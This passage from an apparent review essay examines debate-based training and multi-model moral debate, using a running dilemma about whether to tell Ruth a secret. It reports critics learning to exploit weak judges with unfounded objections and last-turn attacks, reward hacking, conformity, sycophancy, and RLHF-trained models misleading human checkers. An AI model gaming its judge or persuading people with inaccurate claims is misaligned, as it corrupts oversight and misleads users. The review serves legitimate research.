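Wells, Velja and others ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also with mathematics problems and a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues report, the solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In one version, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first and attack its solution in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

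The solver could improve while its judge got worse, probably because training depends only on how solutions to the same problem score relative to one another. Suppose a correct solution used to receive a reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.5, and the critic's attacks lower these to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge now rejects both solutions most of the time, but training still favours the correct one because it scores higher. The solver stops learning only when the attacks remove the difference, and it gets worse if they push the rewards for correct solutions below those for wrong ones.

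The setups also differed. The policy that Wells and colleagues used had already mastered most of their easier problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Some of its later gains may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and didn't need to restrict their policy. The word limit on their critic also left it less room for rhetoric. With so many differences, nobody can say which one kept the judge more reliable in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Carro and colleagues describe judge exploitation as an unsolved problem for debate training.

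The critic may not need training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those that a weak judge scored highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate, which is reward hacking without changing the model's weights. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect. Also selecting the critic's most effective objections made almost no further difference.

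Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, because a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver brought no improvement in their preliminary experiments. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 questions. They also relied on selection, which can find only arguments that the original model might already have written, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually develop new tricks that a fixed critic may not be able to counter. Whether the critic needs to learn too matters for ethics, because a critic that never trains against the judge can't learn to manipulate it.

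### Learning from two conflicting answers

Some methods use disagreement without asking a judge to pick a winner. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, then showed it two of them and had it consider both and answer again. In the more successful version, the two solutions gave the model's two most common answers. An automatic checker scored both the original solutions and the new answers, giving +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers shuffled the order of the two solutions so that the model couldn't learn to just trust the first.

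The researchers compared training on conflicting solutions with ordinary training on the same problems. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 56.3 per cent on four mathematics tests when it answered alone, compared with 52.7 per cent after ordinary training. The difference was larger in group discussions. Five copies of the model trained on conflicting solutions improved from 56.7 per cent by majority vote to 61.6 per cent after reading one another's solutions, while five copies of the ordinary model went from 54.2 to 53.6 per cent. The new method also gave the model extra attempts at each problem, which may account for part of its advantage.

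This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to get more out of a disagreement, and because a checker determined the reward, the model could not earn it by persuading a judge. A developer could easily show a model one answer that recommends telling Ruth and another that recommends silence. But the method also needs a checker to determine which of the model's new answers deserves +1, and none exists for this question.

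### Letting the majority decide

Researchers can also train models through debate without known answers. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, first released in September 2025, three copies of a model answered a problem, read one another's reasoning and answered again. The researchers treated the final majority answer as correct. In their most successful versions, they trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to this answer over reasoning that led to a different one.

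On mathematics, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model working alone rose from 22.9 to 46.0 per cent on one test and from 57.9 to 77.4 per cent on another. Training on the majority's answers worked nearly as well as training on the true ones. With one training method, the group's accuracy on the two tests reached 44.8 and 84.2 per cent with the majority's labels, compared with 48.6 and 83.2 per cent with the true ones.

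The researchers had limited answers to 256 tokens, and part of the improvement came from learning to finish within that limit. Before training, their smallest model scored 3.8 per cent on a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing would get about 20 per cent. With a score that far below chance, many of its answers must have been incomplete or unreadable. The improvements persisted without the limit, however, so the model had learned more than how to keep its answers short.

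The majority answer is a useful guide in mathematics because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, and the copies that get it right all agree. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems where the majority is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. When the majority is wrong, training rewards the mistake and makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that when a model is rewarded for matching the majority, the probability of its most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

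In the café case, suppose that a model recommends silence in 60 per cent of its answers and telling Ruth in the other 40 per cent. If three copies vote independently, silence wins with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

As a simplification, suppose each round of training raises the share of answers recommending silence to the chance that silence wins the vote. Over five rounds, the share rises from 60 per cent to 65, 72, 80, 90 and then 97, although no new consideration is introduced. If the model had started with 60 per cent in favour of telling Ruth, that share would have risen to 97 per cent instead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training of this kind as a race between the leading answers.

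Discussion before the vote could help if one copy mentions that Ruth can't replace her savings and the others change their minds. But if that copy doesn't persuade them, training teaches the model to avoid the reasoning that contained the most important fact. The researchers warn that their method may amplify a model's biases. The trained model would also do well on many consistency tests, since it would give the same verdict nearly every time.

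Researchers can catch such failures when they have an answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the majority reward jumped suddenly at about the time accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model ended up giving the final answer 0 to unrelated science questions, even when its own working had reached the right result. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. A model trained this way on moral questions might answer all of them with "talk to everyone involved and be honest", and researchers might not suspect a collapse because the answer sounds sensible.

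### From mathematics to ethics

Judge hacking is probably a danger in ethics too. Most of the tricks that the solver and critic learned, such as an authoritative tone, long objections and invented mistakes, have little to do with mathematics. The benefit of an opponent may partly carry over, because moral arguments also contain factual claims that a critic can show to be false.

If a mathematical solution is right, every objection that claims to overturn its answer is mistaken, and a careful judge can in principle discover this. But in a dilemma like the café case, the critic can truthfully object both to telling Ruth and to keeping quiet. The judge has to decide how much the objection matters, and the reward teaches the solver whatever weighting the judge applies. The solver might also learn to give vague advice that is hard to criticize.

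Kenton and colleagues themselves warn that without an objective truth to anchor it, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive, flattering or plausible. Their judge also assessed only the final answer, so a solution could earn the full reward despite faulty reasoning. That is tolerable in a mathematics contest, but in moral training the reasoning is a large part of what developers want to improve.

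The answer key also let the researchers see that accuracy had collapsed without a word limit and that a limit of 150 words was still safe. With moral dilemmas, which lack an answer key, they might have seen a critic win nearly every debate and concluded that the solver's advice was poor. Elasky and colleagues also used known answers to show that a critic helps an untrained judge only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers.

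For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models, then checking the results with a more powerful judge that was kept out of training. This could expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training. It would help less if both judges had learned the same moral blind spot from similar training data.

Developers could also mix in moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, and stop training if the model's answers to these get worse. But this check might miss a model that still gets the easy questions right but has learned that a stirring line about loyalty wins the argument about Ruth.

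## Moral debates between models without further training

Several research groups have had existing models debate moral questions, in some cases thousands of times, without changing any weights. The transcripts show which models concede, which arguments come up and what groups of models conclude, but not what a model would learn from being trained on them.

Suppose two models discuss the café case and one changes its answer from staying silent to telling Ruth. It may now account for something it had missed, such as that she can't replace her savings, which would be an improvement. It may have switched because the other model disagreed, which is conformity. Or it may have switched only because it had to answer again, which is drift. In each case, it might write the same polite sentence about finding the other model's point persuasive.

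### Who gives way in everyday quarrels

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate in pairs about posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. From 3,272 posts, they chose the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. For each post, the models had to decide whether the writer was to blame, the other party was, both were, neither was, or the post left out too much to tell. They debated for up to four rounds and stopped once they agreed. The researchers told them to prioritize finding the correct verdict over reaching agreement.

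In the simultaneous format, each model gave its verdict before seeing the other's. The pairs agreed immediately on half to two thirds of the posts. The table shows the share of all posts on which each model later changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Changed its first verdict | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |
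| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |

GPT-4.1, the model least likely to change its verdict, was also the most lenient. In the first round it blamed only the other party in about 80 per cent of posts, while Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. Because GPT-4.1 hardly ever switched, pairs that included it mostly reached verdicts like its own. An adviser built from such a pair would therefore usually tell people that they had done nothing wrong.

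GPT-4.1 behaved differently in the turn-taking format, where the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. Nearly 90 per cent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 went first. Gemini also tended to agree with whichever model had spoken before it.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to measure these tendencies. GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict were 9.2 times as high if another model had already chosen it in the current round. So if GPT-4.1 would otherwise have chosen that verdict half of the time, it would now choose it 90 per cent of the time. The odds were multiplied by 5.2 for Gemini and by 1.03 for Claude, so Claude was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict were also 8.3 times as high if it had chosen that verdict itself in the previous round. It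 seems to have stayed with the first verdict in the conversation, whether that was its own or another model's.

When all three models debated, the speaking order also affected the verdict, so someone asking about Martin's secret could get different advice depending on that order. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, more than 70 per cent of debates ended with the writer cleared of blame, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second.

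The models' stated reasons changed along with their verdicts. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent in debates that never reached agreement. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal boundaries and autonomy. Real persuasion could explain this pattern, but conformity would probably produce it too, because a model that changed its verdict only to agree would still have to justify it and could repeat the reasons its opponent had just given.

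The researchers also had each model judge every post alone, three times. GPT-4.1's first verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict about 86 per cent of the time, Claude's 71 to 78 per cent and Gemini's only about 54 per cent. The models hadn't yet seen any opposing argument, so the mismatches came from chance and from the debate instructions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so their results can't show how many of the later changes in verdict would happen again.

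Models that often revise their verdicts don't necessarily reach agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, changed its verdict in 45 per cent of cases, more than any other model, but its debates ended without agreement about twice as often as those of a larger version.

### Groups that accept more harm

When people discuss moral dilemmas in groups, they become somewhat more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of many. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models do the same. Two or three copies of a model discussed a dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree on how acceptable a decision was, from 1 to 7. Each copy then gave a final score in private, and the researchers compared these scores with those the same model gave when working alone.

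Groups of models gave higher scores than single models in personal dilemmas, where someone must harm a person directly, such as by pushing one person to save five. The estimated effect was 0.594 on a log-odds scale, so the odds of a score above any given level were about 1.8 times as high. If a model gave a score of at least 5 in 20 per cent of cases on its own, it would do so in about 31 per cent as part of a group. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Scores did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where flipping a switch causes the harm.

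One of their published discussions concerns a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children to be killed, because otherwise both will die. The two copies' first four scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first copy had already mentioned the coercion and the chance to save one child when it gave its 2. The second adds the lasting guilt and trauma, which hardly make the choice more acceptable, and later calls it an act of "moral resilience". Each reply begins by praising the previous message. The discussion gives little reason for the rise in scores, although many people would defend a 5.

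Keshmirian and colleagues argue that human groups shift because they care more about consequences, whereas models shift for various other reasons, such as a greater willingness to break rules. Their evidence about the models is hard to interpret. They report that groups of models became more impartial between people overall, but their results by model show no significant increase in impartiality for any of the six, and a greater acceptance of harming people as a means in five.

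The experiment also had no condition in which a single model reread and revised its own answer six times. The solo model answered once, while each copy in a group kept reconsidering the same case. A solo model's answers might also drift upwards with repeated revision, so the researchers can't tell how much of the shift came from the discussion.

People also disagree about whether the shift is an improvement. Utilitarians may welcome it in the case of the five people, while those who think it is wrong to use a bystander this way will consider it a change for the worse.

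### Five models and a car without brakes

In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey published in 2018, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, gave 1,000 such dilemmas to five different models. The models voted privately, then saw one another's votes and reasons and had up to five rounds to agree. They were unanimous in 36.4 per cent of the dilemmas at the start and in 94.7 per cent by the end.

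The researchers measured how much each of nine features, such as being human, young or a law-abiding pedestrian, changed the chance of being spared. They then averaged the absolute differences between the models' results and people's:

distance = (|m₁ − h₁| + … + |m₉ − h₉|) / 9,

where m is the effect of a feature on the models' choices and h its effect on people's. The distance was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 for the group decisions, so discussion moved the models further from people. The change was largest for the choice between humans and animals, where the difference grew from 0.030 to 0.368 because the groups settled on almost always saving humans.

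This measure penalises any firm rule, though. If 80 per cent of people would spare a human over an animal and 20 per cent would spare the animal, the effect is 0.6. A group that always spares the human has an effect of 1, so its distance from people is 0.4, even though it always gives the answer most people give. Majority voting alone would also increase this distance. If five models independently spare the human 80 per cent of the time, their majority does so 94 per cent of the time. Todorov and colleagues compared the group decisions with the pooled private votes, not with majority votes, so some of the change may have come from combining five opinions into one.

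That can't explain everything. Before the discussion, the models leaned the opposite way from people on whether a pedestrian was obeying the law, and afterwards they leaned further that way. But on age and gender, the groups ended up closer to people.

The evidence of conformity is clearer. Starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing its vote by about 27. Qwen changed its vote most often, and its distance from human preferences rose from 0.111, the smallest of any model, to 0.320. Longer messages were also associated with more vote changes, but models may write more about difficult cases or when explaining a change of mind.

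Todorov and colleagues sensibly decline to call the group decisions morally worse. The survey recorded people's preferences without discussion, and nobody knows how five people would have decided after talking for five rounds.

### Debating in character

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had models debate in character. They created 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and gave them to four models. The personas judged 131 written accounts of disputes, mostly between partners, relatives or friends, chosen because they split human readers evenly. They rated each dispute from 1 (blame the writer) to 5 (blame the others). Personas that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds.

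Politics and personality had the strongest effects. Left-wing libertarian personas blamed the writer least and right-wing authoritarian ones most. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often, while personas low in openness or agreeableness did so less often. When those personas did reach agreement, they had more often kept their original answer.

Such personas would make it easy to generate disagreement for training, since one model could argue about Ruth from hundreds of starting points. But a developer who rewarded the winning side would partly reward being disagreeable. The personas also reflect what a model associates with, say, a conservative from Brazil, and those associations may be stereotypes.

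The models became more confident during the debates, assigning a higher probability to the score they chose. This happened whether or not they had changed their score, so rising confidence is poor evidence that a debate has brought a model closer to a good answer. Giving the model a part in the story also had a large effect. GPT-4o's average score for the same events was 3.30 when it imagined being the writer and 1.82 when it imagined being the opponent.

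Sachdeva and van Nuenen found large order effects in their turn-taking format, but Liu and colleagues found that reversing who spoke first made no significant difference to agreement or confidence. However, Liu and colleagues' personas had all given a score before the debate began, while the second model in the turn-taking format had not yet committed to a position.

### Arguing for and against their own views

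Debate is supposed to favour honest speakers. Most experiments count a debater as honest if it defends the answer marked correct, but a debater can sincerely believe a wrong answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before asking them to argue.

They collected 300 questions: 200 from MoralChoice, 50 moral cases from psychology and 50 contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash several times, treated a model's most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the question. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. They admit this is a fairly weak test of belief.

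The researchers then described to the model a judge designed to disagree with its belief, and let it choose which answer to defend. For example, a model that put duty before revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. All four models switched sides far more often with such a description than without one. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would reply, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The researchers call this sycophancy, but they had told the models to win, so choosing the answer the judge would like was also a sensible way to follow instructions.

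The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. It judged debates between each pair of models, with three speeches of about 200 words per side. The debaters spoke at the same time in one format and took turns in the other. When they took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, well beyond what chance would explain.

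Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess, in which debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

When the debaters spoke at the same time, o3 had the highest rating, 110.7, and Gemini the lowest, −88.3. The formula gives o3 a 76 per cent chance of beating Gemini, and o3 won 80 per cent of their debates. The researchers calculated separate ratings for debates in which a model defended its own belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models did better when they defended their own belief, and they also won more often in consultancy when they did so.

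By contrast, when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments that one model had written for and against its own belief on the same question, it found the arguments against the belief clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more.

To explain why better arguments lost, Carro and colleagues cite research on human liars, who have to work harder than honest people and often tell longer, more elaborate stories. A reader might mistake this elaboration for quality. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation may not apply to models, since lying doesn't necessarily take them more effort.

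The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation for the wins. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave its more frequent answer to a question in an average of 84.5 per cent of 24 judgments, compared with about 58 per cent expected from coin tosses. If the judge shares the debaters' belief and picks that answer 85 per cent of the time whatever anyone says, debaters will win 85 per cent of debates when defending their belief and 15 per cent when arguing against it, even though sincerity makes no difference. The judge probably shared many of these beliefs, because some of the questions were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have.

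Carro and colleagues recognise that the judge's opinions mattered, but they didn't measure them beforehand in this study, although they did in a 2026 study of human and model judges. A cleaner comparison would use questions on which two debaters hold opposite beliefs. Each answer would then be sincere for one model and insincere for the other, so researchers could compare how well the two models defend the same answer.

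The fictional judges may also have distorted the results. The instructions for the opening speeches described the judge's personality, so a model arguing for revenge may have appealed to a preference for revenge that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't have. Since the personalities were meant to oppose the models' beliefs, this would have weakened the insincere arguments most.

The higher quality ratings may have little to do with lying either, because defending an unpopular answer takes more work. Someone who thinks the trainer should be honest can just say so, while the other side has to find examples and attack the obvious objection. The ratings also came from a different model, which judged single arguments, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had to decide which answer was right. It is consistent to find a case for keeping Martin's secret clever and still conclude that you should tell Ruth.

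The researchers believe their results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The consultancy results make this doubtful, because models also won more often when they argued for their own view with no opponent to refute them.

The choice of reward would matter a great deal in training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded the quality of essays, while Kenton and colleagues rewarded winning the judge's votes. On these 145 questions, rewarding quality would have favoured arguments against the model's own view and rewarding winning would have favoured arguments for it, in both cases regardless of whether the view was right.

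### Telling improvement from conformity and drift

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that on opinion questions, neither changing position nor keeping it is necessarily a mistake. Researchers can still narrow down what caused a change.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the reasons a model changes its answer. Researchers first ask the model to reconsider without showing it anyone else's answer. In one experiment on questions with known answers, this step alone changed 37 per cent of the answers. If the model keeps its answer, they show it another model's answer without the reasoning. If it still keeps its answer, they add the reasoning. In the café case, a model that switches to telling Ruth at the first step is drifting, and one that switches after seeing only the other model's verdict is conforming. If it switches only after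 reading the argument, something in the argument changed its answer, though that could still be the tone.

Some evidence suggests that models often decide before they write any reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), copies of a 9-billion-parameter model were unanimous more often after debate, and the increase was largest on moral trade-offs, at 37 percentage points. On questions about trade-offs and ethical frameworks, about three quarters of the changes in answer were already fixed after the model read the other answers but before it began to write. The model may have weighed the arguments as it read them, but training it on the explanation it wrote afterwards wouldn't necessarily teach it what had changed its answer.

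A model may also agree in words only. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the hidden states of models that had switched to a unanimous majority's answer, and found that these states often still represented the premise behind the original answer. Small changes in the set-up also affected how often models switched. One model switched on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89 per cent when the researchers hid or removed it.

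Researchers also need a standard that doesn't depend on the debate to know whether a change is an improvement. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) used general knowledge and common-sense questions with an answer key. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B disagreed on a common-sense question and one was right, 86 per cent of the debates did not end with both copies giving the right answer. But on the general knowledge questions, a group of two Qwen models and one Llama got 73.0 per cent right, compared with 66.5 per cent for the better model alone.

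None of the moral experiments has a comparable standard for judging its hard cases. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that divided people, as did Liu and colleagues. Todorov and colleagues used human preferences, which show whether a verdict is popular. Keshmirian and colleagues measured a shift that counts as progress only under some moral theories.

Cases that nearly everyone judges alike could give researchers a partial standard. They could instruct one copy of the model to start on the wrong side, for example by defending the trainer's false qualifications, and see whether the pair moves towards honesty or away from it. If the pair ends up approving the lie, it shouldn't be trusted with a decision about Ruth's savings.

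For harder cases, researchers could give one model a relevant fact that the other lacks. Suppose two models are discussing a case about Ruth's money, and only the first knows that she borrowed it. If the second changes its advice when it learns this, but not when it reads an equally eloquent argument that omits the fact, it has responded to the fact rather than to the eloquence.

Researchers could also retell each case from the other party's side, as in the later version of ELEPHANT, and repeat the debate. This test is hard even for a single model. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested four models and found that in 37.9 per cent of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under superficial changes but changed when the point of view did. If debate made such reversals rarer, that would be evidence that it did more than produce agreement.

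### Debates that settle nothing

A debate can be useful without reaching a verdict. If you are deciding whether to tell Ruth, you may care less about how two models vote than about whether one of them mentions something you had overlooked, such as asking Martin to tell her himself.

Several of the results support this use. GPT-4.1 mentioned boundaries and honest communication more often than its opponents, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy, so reading arguments from two models would probably give you a wider range of considerations than reading arguments from one. The arguments that models wrote against their own beliefs also got high ratings for clarity and evidence, so they may be the best available statement of the other side, even if they don't deserve to win.

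When models are searching for moral considerations, they should write their first answers before seeing each other's, since taking turns led some models to agree almost immediately. Dropping the goal of consensus would also help. The negotiations that Anantaprayoon and colleagues used for training stop once the two copies have a plan, but a search for considerations should continue after they agree.

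An opponent told to disagree will argue even against the obvious answer to an easy question, and may make it look more doubtful than it is. Long discussions can also repeat the same few points, as the copies did when they discussed the wartime parent.

These benefits may not require a debate. Zhu and Lazar got single models to list most of the considerations that experts had named. Researchers could test this by having experts count the relevant considerations in such a list and in a debate transcript of the same length, without knowing which was which. If the debate regularly turned up facts or options that the list missed, those would be worth using as training material, whichever side won.

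## Studies of persuasion in people

The audience in most of those debates was another model, but people read AI-written arguments too. Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about the effect of making such arguments more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that more persuasive debaters led a judge to the right answer more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval made a model's answers more convincing but hardly more accurate.

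### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. When people judged, they picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after hearing a single consultant, and 60 per cent when they had only the question and the two answers.

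To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to win over the judge. Like Arcadia Alignment's selection of solutions, this imitates training without changing any weights. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness gave them a bigger advantage when they defended the right answer. With consultants, the selection helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. These trends come from experiments with model judges, while the experiment with people compared debate with consultancy.

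Accuracy falls partly because half of the consultants defend the wrong answer. If consultants always won, the judge would be right only half of the time. For example, better arguments might raise the share of right consultants the judge believes from 80 to 90 per cent, and the share of wrong ones from 30 to 60 per cent. Consultants would then win 75 per cent of the time instead of 55, but the judge's accuracy would drop from 75 to 65 per cent. In a debate, one side wins only when the other loses, so they can't both win more often.

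Wen and colleagues trained their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), again without an opponent. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts people's approval. One of the trained models answered questions about stories and wrote an argument for each answer. Another wrote programs and was rewarded based on two very simple tests, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests. After training, 35 people had three minutes to check each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

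| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

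Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story experiments. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The policy received only the opening, which in more than 85 per cent of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and its best option was to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They didn't repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. The programming result is less affected, because only about a third of the problems were cut short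 in the same way. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

The two studies from 2024 therefore conflict less than they seem to, since Khan and colleagues also found that persuasion lowered accuracy when nobody could reply. Their debaters also had evidence that the judge could trust. The side with the right answer could usually find a genuine quotation, and the other side couldn't invent one without the program exposing it. Without such a check, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could make up a different story. The rewards also differed, because Khan and colleagues selected arguments for debates in which the other side could answer, whereas the reward model in the story experiments gave high scores to lone arguments it couldn't check.

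### Political opinions and false claims

Political questions are closer to ethics, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of an assigned position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In one experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later.

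Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. In the first, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made no clear difference to persuasion, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. In the second, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted change. As in Khan and colleagues' study, this selection left the model's weights unchanged. Selecting replies this way added 2.3 points to the average change in opinion but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

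Other changes that made models more persuasive caused larger drops in accuracy. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The most persuasive strategy was an instruction to give plenty of facts and evidence, which changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. But when the newer GPT-4o was given this instruction, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

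The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for real facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models may have made more mistakes when they tried to produce more facts. If so, a developer could check the claims and keep most of the persuasive effect. This would make such arguments safer, but it wouldn't improve the verdicts they support.

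Moral language helped less than facts. Moral reframing, which means recasting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than a simple instruction to be persuasive. This is mildly encouraging for moral debate, because people can check facts more easily than appeals to their values. But in the café case, a model could give twenty accurate statistics about failing restaurants without mentioning that Ruth can't replace her savings.

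Later work suggests that people would struggle to match models at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models using the same fact-heavy strategy argued for ten positions on UK policy. They moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary human persuaders, and 5.6 points further than a selected group of more persuasive ones. Such an advantage is worrying if a person has to find the flaws in a model's moral argument without help.

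Neither study shows whether people ended up with better opinions. Someone can reach a sensible view of tax policy because of a false statistic, or a poor view after hearing only true statements that favour one side.

### Advice that is always wrong

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether people notice bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 puzzles about science, logic and probability. People then discussed five of the puzzles with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

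When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive in that case. People trusted the assistants at first and became sceptical only when they saw that the advice was wrong.

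Arguing for the truth gave the assistant little advantage. It helped only when people had been very confident of their first answer, perhaps because they knew enough to resist a bad argument. Khan and colleagues found that debaters arguing for the right answer had a clear advantage, but their judges heard both sides. Jones and colleagues' participants had to find the objections themselves, on puzzles that students in an earlier test had answered correctly only 47 per cent of the time.

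Flattery was the strategy most closely correlated with success, though it may not have caused it. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were better at resisting. In an experiment with feedback, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83 to 65 per cent).

Moral advice rarely comes with this kind of feedback, so an adviser could be wrong about cases like Martin's secret for years without losing your trust.

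### Advice that sounds expert

People often rate moral advice from models highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated explanations of why certain actions were right or wrong, without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's explanations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to writing style.

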